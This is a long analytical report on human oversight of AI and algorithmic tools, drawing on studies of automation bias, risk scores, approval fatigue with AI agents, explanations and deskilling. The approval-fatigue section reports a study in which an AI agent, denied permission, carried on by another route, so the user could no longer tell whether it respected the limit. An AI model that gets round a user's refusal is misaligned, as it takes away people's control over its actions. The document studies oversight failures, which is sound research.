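An office can also try to make each file quicker to read. Employers and others refer people to Britain's Disclosure and Barring Service, which decides who may not work with children or vulnerable adults. The service now attaches an AI-written summary to each referral made through its online portal, and caseworkers see the summary when they first open the case. *An AI Now Reads the Referrals That Decide Who Works With Children* (Illingworth, 2026) quotes the service's October entry in the government's register of algorithms. About 16 people take the first look at roughly 1,200 cases a month. According to the entry, they still review the evidence and make every decision.

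They have a great deal of time compared with reviewers at Cigna. Each person has an average of 75 cases a month, or three to four a day, which would leave nearly two hours per case if they had no other duties. That may be enough for a 60-page file, the maximum length in one round of the tool's testing, but not for a 600-page one. The caseload alone is therefore no reason to assume that the review is a formality.

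Illingworth is more worried about what the summary leaves out. Each point in it has a citation to the original document, so a caseworker can quickly check a statement that looks doubtful. Automated checks also test whether the text follows from the passages the system retrieved. Neither helps if the system never retrieved the page that mattered. To find an omission, the caseworker has to read the whole file, in which case the summary saves her little time. The DBS lists undue reliance on the summaries as a risk, and its remedies include training and "mandatory review of source material". If caseworkers follow that instruction, the tool can help them find their way around a file but cannot replace much of the reading, so a large time saving would be a sign that they are not following it.

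The service has published no accuracy figure, so nobody outside it can estimate p. *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews* (Illingworth, 2026) reports that the Home Office, the British interior ministry, checked 203 summaries from a similar tool and that 45 of them, or 22 percent, failed. The ministry has not published its marking form, and some of the failures may have been trivial. Still, with an error rate anywhere near that and a person's safety at stake, p × L is so large that reading the interview transcript would be worth the time at almost any wage. Asylum applicants could do some of this checking, since they know what they said. But according to the campaigning organisation Open Rights Group, the ministry does not tell them that it uses AI in their case, and they cannot see or correct the summary.

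### Approving what an AI agent does

A caseworker with a risk score judges one output per file, while someone supervising an AI agent, a system that carries out a task in many steps with some independence, may have to judge hundreds. Agents commonly ask for permission before they run a command or change a file. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes how people who keep answering these requests stop paying close attention to what they approve, a problem researchers call approval fatigue. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) records that Anthropic and Perplexity, which both sell agents, named it as a core vulnerability.

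The checking rule helps to explain why. Suppose an agent makes 300 requests in a session and one in a thousand would do serious harm. Thinking about each one for half a minute would take two and a half hours, almost all of it wasted, so approving any single request without thinking seems sensible. Yet the chance of at least one harmful request in the session is about 26 percent. A user who decides on each request separately never weighs that overall risk.

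Many people stop reviewing the requests altogether. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), a study of how agents affect users' files, examined 290 incident reports and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking, typically to avoid answering hundreds of prompts. In 31, the prompt gave the user too little information to judge the request. For example, a request to run a short setup script looks routine, but approving it permits whatever code the script contains. These counts cover only incidents, so they do not show how often people approve requests or how often doing so is harmless.

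We could learn no more from a measured approval rate than from the county office's log of approved flags. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, cautions that repeated approval may come from habit, fatigue or a need to keep moving rather than from growing trust. Refusing can also be more work than it appears. One person in the study turned down several requests, but the agent carried on by another route, and the person could no longer tell whether it respected the limit. The study suggests that prompts should show whether the user could undo the action. In terms of the rule, the user would then know L and could save her attention for the requests where a mistake would be permanent.

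Most of this evidence concerns programmers, who chose their agents and can often test the agents' work. Governments have so far mainly used AI for single steps in a process, so a benefits office may not yet have the problem in this form. If it adopts agents, its caseworkers will be less free than programmers to switch the prompts off, and they may have more reason to click through them. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls the result "oversight saturation" and warns that it can set in long before anything visibly fails.

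Mitchell and colleagues suggest tracking review times for early signs that people may have stopped examining the agent's work. Reviews might get shorter while the approval rate stays the same, or take no longer when the work becomes more complicated. The county office could apply the same test to its flags, using timestamps it probably already has. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that this is a form of workplace surveillance, and that people adjust to whatever their employer measures. A caseworker who knows that her manager tracks review times can leave a file open without reading it.

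## How reviewers treat machine advice

The calculations for the county benefits office used a fixed 80 percent chance that a full check finds an error. In practice, that chance depends partly on how the caseworker treats the tool's output. She may accept a flag even though the payslips in front of her show it is wrong, or dismiss a correct one because she distrusts the tool. Researchers have observed both mistakes, and their results are more mixed than the usual warning that people trust machines too much would suggest.

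### Bias, complacency and sensible reliance

Automation bias means following a machine's output, or missing what it fails to flag, when available evidence points the other way. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) distinguishes errors of commission from errors of omission. A caseworker makes an error of commission if she stops the cleaner's money because of the flag, despite payslips that explain the uneven wages. She makes an error of omission if she passes a claim with an obviously forged letter because the tool did not flag it. Nobody in the county office looks at unflagged claims, so most omissions there would come from the procedure rather than from caseworkers' psychology.

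Complacency concerns attention. A caseworker who has seen two hundred sound flags in a row may stop opening the pay records, which is complacent even if the next flag is also sound. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) summarises a 2010 review by Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey, who traced both complacency and automation bias to how people divide their attention. People were especially likely to skip an independent check when they had a lot else to think about, as they do in an overloaded office.

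Selective adherence means following machine advice when it matches the worker's existing beliefs and discounting it otherwise. A caseworker who suspects that people with two jobs hide income might accept the tool's flag on a cleaner with two jobs at once, but look for an innocent explanation when a retired teacher gets the same score. Her overall rate of agreement with the tool could look normal despite this bias.

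Reviewers can also reject good advice without good reason, which researchers call disuse or algorithm aversion. According to *Trusting the Tool* (2026), false alarms often cause it. If the tool flags everyone with two employers, caseworkers may learn to dismiss all its wage flags, including one that correctly identifies fraud.

Relying on a good system when time is short need not be any of these things. Suppose the tool judges 95 percent of claims correctly, and a caseworker with seven minutes per file would judge 85 percent correctly on her own. She will usually do better to accept its output than to overrule it on a hunch. She will then accept five wrong outputs in every hundred, and someone who later examined only those five might call her biased.

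To tell reasonable reliance from bias, the office could give comparable files to caseworkers with and without the score, under the same time limit. If those who see the score make better decisions, relying on it is reasonable in the time they have. The office could also plant files with known errors. A caseworker who relies on the tool sensibly should overrule it more often on those files than on sound ones, and trust it less for the kinds of claim it often gets wrong. If she accepts a wrong flag with the contradicting payslip on her screen and enough time to read it, bias is a more likely explanation. Even if her reliance is reasonable, the office may be wrong to give her only seven minutes.

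### Errors corrected minus correct outputs spoiled

Review helps claimants if it leaves fewer mistakes than the tool would have made alone. The simplest measure is the number of errors the reviewer corrects minus the number of correct outputs she wrongly overturns. Suppose 100 of the tool's 1,000 outputs are wrong. The reviewer fixes 30 of those but overturns 45 of the 900 correct ones. That leaves 115 errors, 15 more than without review. The office's log would contain 75 overrides, which a manager could easily take as a sign of careful work.

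In symbols, the net correction is

f × W − s × R

where W is the number of wrong outputs, R the number of correct ones, f the share of wrong outputs that she fixes, and s the share of correct outputs that she spoils. Review reduces errors only if f/s is greater than R/W. Here R/W is 9, so she has to be more than nine times as likely to overturn a wrong output as a correct one. She overturns 30 percent of the wrong ones and 5 percent of the correct ones, a ratio of only six. If the developer improved the tool until 2 percent of its outputs were wrong, she would need a ratio above 49. A reviewer whose skill never changes can therefore help with a poor tool and do harm with a good one.

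The count gives every mistake equal weight, but mistakes are rarely equally bad. If the 30 errors she fixed were wrongly stopped payments that would have cost claimants $600 each, and the 45 she introduced were overpayments of $200 each, her review prevented $18,000 of harm and caused $9,000. To make this comparison, an office also needs to know which outputs were wrong, and it seldom does. Experiments are useful partly because the researchers already know the right answers.

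Reviewers' accuracy without the advice matters as well. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) had 46 physicians answer 16 dermatology questions each, first on their own and then after seeing an answer and its sources from CORA, an assistant built on a language model. Their accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 percent. They changed a wrong answer to the right one in 110 cases and a right answer to a wrong one in 23, a net gain of 87 correct answers.

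That calculation is the right one for deciding whether to give physicians the assistant, but judging them as its overseers requires comparing their results with those of CORA alone. The published counts imply that CORA was right in 644 of the 736 cases, or 87.5 percent. The physicians avoided 31 of its 92 errors but ended up with a wrong answer in 67 cases where it had been right, which left them with 36 fewer correct answers than CORA alone.

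When the physicians had been right and CORA was wrong, they kept their own answer 64.6 percent of the time. They abandoned a correct answer in 15 of 23 cases when they thought at least one of the cited sources supported CORA's answer, compared with 2 of 25 when they did not. Some of the harm therefore came from physicians who had looked at the evidence and misjudged it, which more time might not have prevented. The questions came from medical question banks, which probably suited a language model better than a patient in a clinic would.

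*AI Consilium* (2026) reviews three more randomised trials of doctors working with AI, with similar results. In the earliest, from 2024, access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve doctors' diagnostic reasoning, although GPT-4 did well on its own. In trials from 2025 and 2026, doctors with AI scored higher than doctors with conventional resources, but not reliably higher than the AI alone. The doctors were using the model as an aid and had not been assigned to look for its mistakes, so they might have caught more as overseers. Still, we can't assume that adding a qualified person to a strong system improves its answers.

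### Wrong advice and short deadlines

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes perhaps the clearest demonstration of automation bias, a 2023 experiment on reading mammograms by Thomas Dratsch and colleagues. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale, with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to make the system seem credible, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

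Inexperienced radiologists gave the correct rating 79.7 percent of the time when the suggestion was right and 19.8 percent of the time when it was wrong. The figures were 81.3 and 24.8 percent for moderately experienced radiologists, and 82.3 and 45.5 percent for very experienced ones. Experience helped a good deal, but even the very experienced group gave the wrong rating more than half the time when the suggestion was wrong.

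At the experiment's 30 percent error rate, these percentages imply that for every 1,000 suggestions, the very experienced readers would fix roughly 137 errors and spoil 124 correct ratings, a net gain of 13. The inexperienced readers would fix about 59 and spoil 142. If only 10 percent of the suggestions were wrong and the readers behaved the same way, even the very experienced group would introduce about 114 more errors than they fixed, though readers might behave differently with a better system. The researchers also made up the suggestions, so the experiment measures how people respond to what they believe is AI advice, in a setting where it was wrong unusually often.

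People also correct fewer errors when correcting takes more work, which fits the rule for when a check is worth the time. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with suggestions from an AI system. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if doing so took extra effort or if they had a favourable view of AI.

Few studies vary the time limit directly. One that does, *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026), asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images. They did this alone, and again at least two weeks later with an AI system's estimate on the screen. Half the images in each round came with a ten-second countdown. An estimate counted as correct if it fell on the right side of 25 percent, the minimum for a common form of DNA sequencing.

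Correct AI advice moved an expert to the right side of the threshold in 29 of the 560 assisted estimates, while wrong advice moved an expert from the right side to the wrong side in 38. This is a net loss of nine compared with the experts' own first estimates, though some experts might have changed their answers after two weeks anyway. Yet the assisted estimates were on average closer to the true percentage. The AI may have done slight harm if a hospital cares about the threshold, but it would help a researcher who needs good estimates.

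There were 19 harmful switches with the countdown and 19 without it. In those cases, the estimates were off by an average of 27.8 percentage points with the countdown and 19.4 without it, but with so few cases the difference could be chance. *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (2024), which appears to analyse the same experiment, reports that the experts also relied more on the AI under time pressure. Their average reliance rose from 0.49 to 0.55, on a scale from 0 (ignoring its advice) to 1 (adopting it completely).

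For most images, relying a little more on the AI seems to have been a sensible response to the ten-second countdown rather than bias, even if it made some mistakes worse. Without the AI, the countdown raised the experts' average error from 13.6 to 15.3 points. With the AI, their average error was 11.7 points without the countdown and 12.2 with it, so rushed experts with the AI did better than unhurried experts without it.

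*How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) found, in an experiment with advice from generative AI, that people under time pressure took less of the good advice, took more of the bad, and were less accurate overall. They seem to have become worse at telling good advice from bad, because simply trusting the AI more should have led them to take more of the good advice as well. By contrast, when people were threatened with losing money, they spent 40 percent longer on their initial decision and 10 percent longer considering the AI's advice.

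Earlier studies of time pressure also conflict. Rosbach and colleagues cite one in which people relied more on automation when time was short, and another in which they relied less. Having ten seconds to review an image is also very different from having seven minutes to review a file of payslips. The evidence that hurry makes review worse is stronger than any evidence about which way reviewers will err.

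### Advice that fits what the reviewer believes

In 2023 the political scientists Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc published three experiments in the Netherlands in which people judged teachers using a prediction of the teachers' performance. The prediction contradicted other evidence in the file. Some participants believed that an algorithm had produced it, and others that a human expert had. In the first experiment, with 605 participants, people followed the algorithm no more than the expert, and Alon-Barkat and Busuioc concluded that there was no automation bias. Participants could still have given too much weight to the prediction, whoever they thought had made it.

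The second experiment, with 904 participants, also varied the teacher's ethnic background. People were more inclined to follow a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority, again whether it came from an algorithm or an expert. The third, with 1,345 civil servants, found no such selective adherence. It took place shortly after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which an algorithm contributed to discrimination against families, and Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suspect that the scandal made officials more alert. If they are right, the result may not last or hold in countries without such a scandal.

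*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, a study from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, tested professionals in hiring and lending. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues first had 528 members of the public do sums and decide how much of a loan to repay. They then asked 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany to choose an employee or borrower from each of 12 pairs of these people, and paid the professionals according to how one of their choices had performed.

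About a third of the professionals decided alone. Another third saw grades from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and the rest saw grades from a "generic" AI that used both and favoured men and Germans. The researchers told both AI groups which kind they had, and warned the generic group that relying on its AI might lead them to discriminate.

The professionals were equally likely to follow either AI, but did not follow either very much. Even when one applicant's overall grade was two steps higher, they chose that applicant only about 55 percent of the time. Most would have earned more by always following the AI's recommendation, so Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that the problem was algorithm aversion, not automation bias.

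But the weak influence was enough to pass on the discrimination. Professionals without an AI somewhat favoured women. With the fair AI this preference disappeared, and with the generic AI it turned into a preference for men. The generic AI also increased discrimination against Italians, and the fair AI did not remove the nationality bias. A reviewer can reject most of a system's advice and still make decisions biased in the same direction. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), the Commission's summary of the study, warns that human oversight may perpetuate discrimination.

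The study gives only limited support for selective adherence. Professionals who said they preferred men or Germans did choose them more often, but this was equally true with either AI and without AI. The study also shows that whether overseers make a net correction depends on what counts as correct. Rejecting the generic AI's advice usually cost the professionals money, so it was a mistake from the standpoint of an employer who cares only about performance, but it may have been the best thing the overseer could do from the standpoint of an applicant whom the law protects from discrimination.

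Discrimination is hard to detect in a single decision. HCAMag's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias* describes a University of Washington experiment in which people chose three of five candidates to interview, first without an AI and then with simulated recommendations that were neutral, moderately biased or severely biased. The four qualified candidates had equal credentials, so almost any individual choice among them was defensible. The participants' choices tended to mirror the AI's racial bias, but this was visible only when the researchers looked at the choices together.

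### Judges who overrule risk scores

Many American courts give judges a score for the risk that a defendant will offend again or miss a hearing. Green reports that the supreme courts of Indiana and Wisconsin allowed such scores in sentencing, reasoning that judges keep their discretion. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI and judicial decisions, finds that judges in several studies frequently used that discretion to override the scores, and finds no sign that judges treat the scores as a shortcut. In Virginia, a sentencing tool's recommendations affected judges' decisions less over time, whereas one would expect them to have more effect if judges were growing complacent.

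In the best experiment in this field, a randomised trial with 1,891 cases, judges saw recommendations from a tool called the Public Safety Assessment in some cases but not in others. They followed the recommendation 70 percent of the time, but that figure does not measure reliance, because they would have made many of the same decisions without the tool. How often they wrongly predicted reoffending did not differ significantly between the two groups of cases, so the tool seems to have had little effect on accuracy.

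A net correction for judges is hard to calculate. If a judge jails a defendant despite a low score, nobody can find out whether that person would have offended on release. Researchers try to get around this by studying courts that assign cases at random to strict and lenient judges. Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang used this method on 62 judges and found that some outperformed the algorithm. The more successful judges seem to have made good use of information the algorithm lacked, such as aggravating circumstances. The less successful ones were more likely to jail people with an out-of-state address, which predicted little.

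Reviewers can also override machine advice more often for one race than another. *Ghosting the Machine* (2023) describes a Kentucky tool meant to reduce the number of people held before trial. Judges ignored its recommendations of leniency more often for Black defendants than for similar white defendants. The racial gap widened, and the total number of releases did not rise. An audit that checked only whether judges followed the tool too readily would have missed this pattern.

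### Screeners who resisted the scores

Child-protection agencies in several American counties use scores to help decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, call screeners see a score from 1 to 20. When De-Arteaga and colleagues studied them, screeners needed a supervisor's approval to dismiss a case in the highest-risk category. For some time after the county introduced the tool in August 2016, a technical fault fed it wrong data, which made some displayed scores too high or too low. De-Arteaga and colleagues later recalculated the scores and compared both versions with the screeners' decisions on 11,802 reports from before and after the tool's introduction.

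After the tool was introduced, the screeners' decisions aligned more closely with its estimates of risk. But their decisions matched the recalculated scores, which they had never seen, more closely than the faulty scores on their screens. Of the cases that showed a score between 11 and 15, they sent almost 60 percent for investigation if the recalculated score was higher, and about 30 percent otherwise. Among the cases that should have been in the highest-risk category, they sent about the same share for investigation whatever score they saw.

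Screeners were less good at noticing scores that were too high. They investigated 66 percent of the cases shown as highest-risk and 57 percent of those wrongly shown as highest-risk, which gave the families in the second group only modest protection. Many of the wrong scores were close to the right ones, and the recalculated score is only the tool's best estimate and does not show whether a child was in danger. However, some independent evidence supports the screeners' judgment. When they sent an underestimated case for investigation, the agency was much more likely to offer the family services than in other cases with similar scores on the screen.

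For *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026) transcribed recordings of caseworker teams in Douglas County, Colorado, discussing 207 reports. Some teams had access to a risk score, which they looked at only after reading the file and reaching a first judgment. The researchers found only two cases in which a high score changed the decision, and no statistical association between scores and decisions.

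When a score matched the team's view, nobody questioned it. "If your decision is supported, and it's not the opposite [...] you're good," one caseworker said. When it didn't, the team usually explained it away, for example by saying that the tool gave too much weight to a family's history or, correctly, that it did not take the current report into account. Caseworkers dismissed mid-range scores as useless. They knew that researchers were recording them, and many did not understand how the tool worked.

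This is strong evidence against blind obedience but weaker evidence of good oversight. A team that accepts only the scores it already agrees with will rarely learn anything from the tool. We cannot say whether the teams were right to hold firm without knowing what happened to the children. *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026) reports a randomised evaluation of 4,752 child referrals in Northampton County, Pennsylvania, in which some supervisors received a risk score along with the usual records. The scores led to more services and foster placements for the children at highest predicted risk, changed little for the others, and reduced later reports of maltreatment. Caseworkers who dismiss such scores may be rejecting help that would protect children.

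### What the resisting reviewers had

De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest several reasons why the Allegheny screeners caught errors. The screeners had access to the underlying records, where the family's history was correct even when the score was wrong, and they had time to read them. They had also learned to decide cases before the tool existed, so they knew how to interpret the records without it. Finally, the tool displayed only a number, without a summary of the underlying data that might have persuaded them not to check the records.

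In Douglas County, teams of several people spent an average of 12 minutes on each report, discussed it together, and formed a view before they saw the score. Deciding first probably explains part of their resistance to the score, since people who have just agreed on a decision have a reason to defend it. The physicians who used CORA also answered first, but they changed their minds far more often. Deciding first may protect a reviewer's judgment without helping her recognise when the machine is right. Judges have different advantages, including public accountability, which De-Arteaga and colleagues say reduces automation bias.

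None of these studies varied the conditions one by one, so the explanations remain plausible guesses. The county benefits office would lack most of the conditions anyway. Its caseworker receives the cleaner's claim already flagged as suspicious and has to judge it alone, without time to read the pay records properly.

Offices may also lose experience over time. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making*, a study of child-abuse hotline screening, found that less experienced workers followed the scores more closely than did senior colleagues who had screened cases before the tool arrived. New workers may come to rely on a tool less as they gain experience, but they may never learn to decide without it. In an office with high turnover, everyone who remembers how to judge a claim from its payslips could be gone within a few years.

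## Lack of expertise: what an overseer would need to know

A caseworker needs to know how to judge a claim from its payslips, how the tool works, and how often its flags are right. A benefits officer with twenty years' experience may know nothing about the software, which may have been built by an engineer who knows nothing about benefit rules.

### Three ways to get one claim wrong

Suppose the county's rules average a claimant's wages over four weeks. The cleaner earned more than the limit in one week but much less in the other three, so her average is below the limit and she is entitled to her payment. A caseworker who has never learned the averaging rule sees the high week and stops the payment. The caseworker lacks knowledge of the subject and could have made the same mistake without the tool.

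A colleague who knows the rule finds nothing wrong with the payslips. But she doesn't know which records the tool uses, and assumes it found something she can't see, such as a hidden bank account. She suspends the payment and asks for a year of statements. The tool used only the same payslips and reacted to the variation in them. She lacks knowledge of the system: what the developer built it for, what data it uses and where it fails. The EDPS warns that operators often defer in this way when a system handles complex data and they feel unqualified to challenge it.

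Suppose that one payslip is missing and nobody can get it before the payment run. Even a caseworker who knows the rules and the software has to decide how much suspicion the flag justifies. If she takes a score of 90 out of 100 to mean a 90 percent chance that the claim is wrong, she will probably stop the payment. To decide sensibly, she needs to know the error rate, meaning how often flags on claims like this one are mistaken.

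Knowledge of the subject protects people from at least some bad advice. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers examined brain scans for aneurysms, which are bulges in an artery, with and without markings from an AI system. Some markings pointed to harmless features that resemble an aneurysm. Inexperienced readers rated such scans as normal in 19 of 30 readings without the markings but in only 7 of 30 with them. Very experienced readers rated them as normal in 19 of 30 readings with or without the markings. *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* found a similar difference in radiography, where wrong feedback lowered accuracy by 9.6 percent among students and 4.3 percent among qualified radiographers.

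### What a flag is worth

A caseworker does not know a tool's error rate from her experience with claims, and the figure a developer is likely to advertise can mislead her. Suppose the office receives 10,000 claims a year, of which 200 are wrong. The tool flags 160 of those 200, along with 460 of the 9,800 sound claims. It misjudges 500 claims, the 40 wrong ones it misses and the 460 sound ones it flags, so the developer can truthfully call it 95 percent accurate.

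Only 160 of the 620 flags are right, or 26 percent, although a caseworker who hears the tool's accuracy figure will naturally think that a flag has a 95 percent chance of being right. Sound claims outnumber wrong ones by 49 to 1, so even a low rate of false alarms produces more flags than there are wrong claims. For the same reason, a tool that never flagged anything would be 98 percent accurate.

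A flag on the cleaner's claim is even less likely to be right. Suppose 500 of the claimants have two employers. Ten of their claims are wrong, the same 2 percent as in the whole county, and the tool flags eight of these. Because it handles uneven wages badly, it also flags 92 of their correct claims. Only 8 percent of the flags on people with two employers are right, compared with 29 percent for everyone else.

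The county also can't take these figures from elsewhere. In a county where 1,000 of 10,000 claims were wrong, a tool that caught the same share of wrong claims and flagged the same share of sound ones would be right about 65 percent of the time when it flagged a claim. A caseworker who learned to trust flags there would be far too suspicious of flagged claims here.

Breast screening works in much the same way. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a Swedish trial in which radiologists supported by AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women and correctly cleared 98.5 percent of the women without cancer. They called back the other 1.5 percent, about 15 women per 1,000, so roughly seven in ten of the women called back did not have cancer. Those women have another examination before anyone treats them, whereas the cleaner may lose her money before anyone reviews her case.

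### What the organisation has to know

A caseworker cannot work out these rates from her own casework, because she sees flags one at a time, seldom learns how they turned out, and never sees the 9,380 claims the tool did not flag. Somebody in the organisation has to test the tool before buying it, understand the developer's documentation, and notice if the tool gets worse.

The county could run the tool on last year's claims and fully check 100 randomly chosen flags. At 25 minutes each, this would take about 42 hours, and the county could estimate the share of correct flags to within about nine percentage points. About 16 of those flags would concern people with two employers, but nobody would look at them separately unless they already suspected a problem.

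Missed errors are much harder to measure. Only 40 of the 9,380 unflagged claims are wrong, so a random sample of 100 has about a 65 percent chance of containing none of them. An office with no one trained in statistics might check such a sample, find no errors, and conclude that the tool catches every error. It might also fail to ask whether the developer's 95 percent refers to claims or flags, and which county the figure comes from.

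Some failures are almost invisible to individual staff, however expert they are. *Augmentation or erosion?* cites an outside evaluation of a model that hospitals were using to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Given one patient who developed sepsis and one who did not, the model would rank them correctly about 63 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. A doctor can notice that a score doesn't fit a particular patient, but routine use did not reveal the model's poor performance across patients. Likewise, the Allegheny screeners could reject individual scores, but they could hardly have learned from single cases that the tool was receiving faulty data.

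There is less evidence about how much of this expertise organisations have. McCormack, Huyskes and colleagues (2025), in *Trust and Transparency in AI*, interviewed 15 people in Ireland and the UK whose employers already used AI in their main business. Ten complained of having to trust blindly that other companies follow the rules. Eight mentioned a lack of tools for assessing AI, and six mentioned a lack of time or resources to test for and reduce bias.

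The researchers found these 15 people through their own professional networks, so the counts are weak evidence of how common the problems are. Twelve of the 15 worked for organisations with more than 1,000 employees. But if staff at large firms accept a supplier's claims without checking them, an office with six caseworkers is unlikely to be better equipped to check them.

An organisation can bring in outside expertise if it is willing to. In 2020 the exams regulator Ofqual used an algorithm to standardise school grades, and about 40 percent of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. According to the EDPS, the Royal Statistical Society had offered to help review the algorithm, but Ofqual responded with non-disclosure agreements and limited engagement.

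### Whether explanations help

A tool that explained its flags might supply some of the knowledge that caseworkers lack. *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections* (Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues, 2021) tested explanations on 220 American clinicians, mostly psychiatrists, who chose antidepressants for invented patients. Each clinician decided five cases alone and 12 with a recommendation that supposedly came from a machine-learning model. A third of the recommendations were deliberately bad. Five specialists had rated the drugs for each patient from 0 (worst) to 1 (best).

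The clinicians averaged 0.357 alone and 0.356 with recommendations, although they would have scored 0.667 by following every recommendation. Bad recommendations lowered the average to 0.299. The average was lowest, at 0.262, when a bad recommendation came with a simple explanation that highlighted four features of the patient's history.

The experiment gives better evidence that simple explanations failed to protect clinicians from bad advice than that the explanations made things worse. Bad recommendations led to an average of 0.262 with a simple explanation and 0.298 with none, a difference that could easily be chance.

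Longer explanations did better in an experiment with radiologists. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) reports that 101 American radiologists were given 20 cases each. Some worked alone, and the others saw one of three kinds of output from the language model GPT-4: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with short justifications, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. Radiologists who saw the step-by-step reasoning were right 12.2 percentage points more often than those who worked alone, and 7.2 points more often than those who saw a diagnosis with little or no explanation.

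Part of this gain probably came from better advice. GPT-4 was right in 80 percent of cases when it wrote out its reasoning and in 75 percent when it gave a bare diagnosis. When Spitzer and colleagues looked only at cases where it was equally right or wrong in every format, the reasoning had no significant effect. That restriction, however, excluded some cases where advice could make the most difference.

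Reading GPT-4's reasoning also doesn't seem to have made radiologists better at rejecting its wrong diagnoses. They accepted about 30 percent of them, compared with between 25 and 31 percent when they saw only a diagnosis. With the list of five diagnoses, they accepted a wrong first choice between 63 and 80 percent of the time. These comparisons are rough because the formats produced errors in different cases. Still, the evidence that explanations help is weakest for catching errors, which is an overseer's main job.

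*AI Knows Best?* (2025), a study of tutoring decisions, found that written reasoning made people more likely to follow wrong advice, while highlighting parts of the text made no noticeable difference. Tutors generally followed wrong advice less than people recruited online did. An explanation may be useful mainly to those who know enough to check it. If the tool reports that the cleaner's wages vary a lot from week to week, an experienced caseworker will recognise the pattern of two part-time jobs, but someone who has never seen that pattern may take the variation as evidence of fraud.

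### What training changes

Training could give caseworkers the knowledge to check an explanation, but it is hard to establish whether training helps them catch errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial of 44 physicians in Pakistan who had taken a 20-hour course on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult advice from ChatGPT. For half of the physicians, the researchers put errors into the advice on three cases. This group scored 73.3 percent for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9 percent for the group given unaltered advice.

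They were still susceptible to bad advice after the course. The course may have helped, but the trial had no untrained group, so it cannot show whether they would have done worse without it.

General familiarity with AI may simply make people more dismissive of its advice. In the antidepressant experiment, clinicians who described themselves as extremely familiar with machine learning chose the recommended drug 5 percent of the time, compared with 34 percent for those with no familiarity. Clinicians with greater familiarity also tended to be slightly more confident and make slightly worse choices. Two thirds of the recommendations were good, so rejecting nearly all of them was a poor strategy. A course that mostly warned caseworkers about AI's mistakes might likewise lead them to dismiss correct flags.

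Teaching people where a particular system fails has better support. *Improving Human-AI Collaboration With Descriptions of AI Behavior* (2023) reports experiments with 225 people on three kinds of task. When participants learned how well a system performed on particular groups of cases, they got better at correcting its failures and relied on it more where it was more accurate. The county's caseworkers might need only one such sentence: "When a claimant has two employers, 8 percent of flags are right." They could read it in a few seconds, but somebody has to test the tool on those claims first.

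How the office presents such information also matters. In *Engaging with AI* (2025), people were better at telling right advice from wrong when the system showed either its confidence in the advice or questions that made them think about it. Showing the system's past performance did not significantly improve their judgment and may have encouraged them to follow wrong advice. Confidence figures can also mislead people if they are high when the advice is wrong, so the office would have to test those too.

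### Losing the practice

A caseworker who knows all this may lose that knowledge if the tool does most of the work. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is the classic version of this argument, made about operators of industrial plants. Designers automate whatever they can and leave people to watch the machinery and take over when it fails. But skills deteriorate without use, so an experienced operator who only watches gradually loses hers. She also needs more skill than usual when she takes over, because something has probably gone wrong with the plant.

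Bainbridge thought that knowledge also depends on practice. People remember what they use often, and they learn how a plant behaves by acting on it and seeing what happens, so classroom teaching alone does little. She mentioned a concern that the automated plants of her day depended on operators who had once run them by hand, and that later generations of operators would not have those skills.

Bainbridge also described a difficulty that practice may not solve, which she called an "impossible task". A company installs a computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, and then asks the operator to check those decisions. If the operator's judgment was not good enough to make them, it is unclear how the operator could tell which ones to accept.

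Her argument applies only partly to a benefits office. A plant operator may have to act within seconds, whereas a caseworker can look up a rule. A caseworker who fully checks some claims every day also gets more practice than an operator watching dials. But caseworkers get little feedback. If a caseworker stops a payment and the claimant does not appeal, she may never find out whether she was right, so she could learn very little from years of checking flags.

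Bainbridge suggested that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training, because people rarely have to intervene. Paying for that training would reduce the savings for an office that bought its tool to save money.

### Colonoscopies with the AI switched off

Medicine provides the best-known evidence that working with AI might weaken people's performance without it. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish clinics. In late 2021 the clinics introduced software that marks possible polyps on the screen during a colonoscopy, a camera examination of the bowel. From then on, the software was active only on some days, so the doctors still did some examinations without it.

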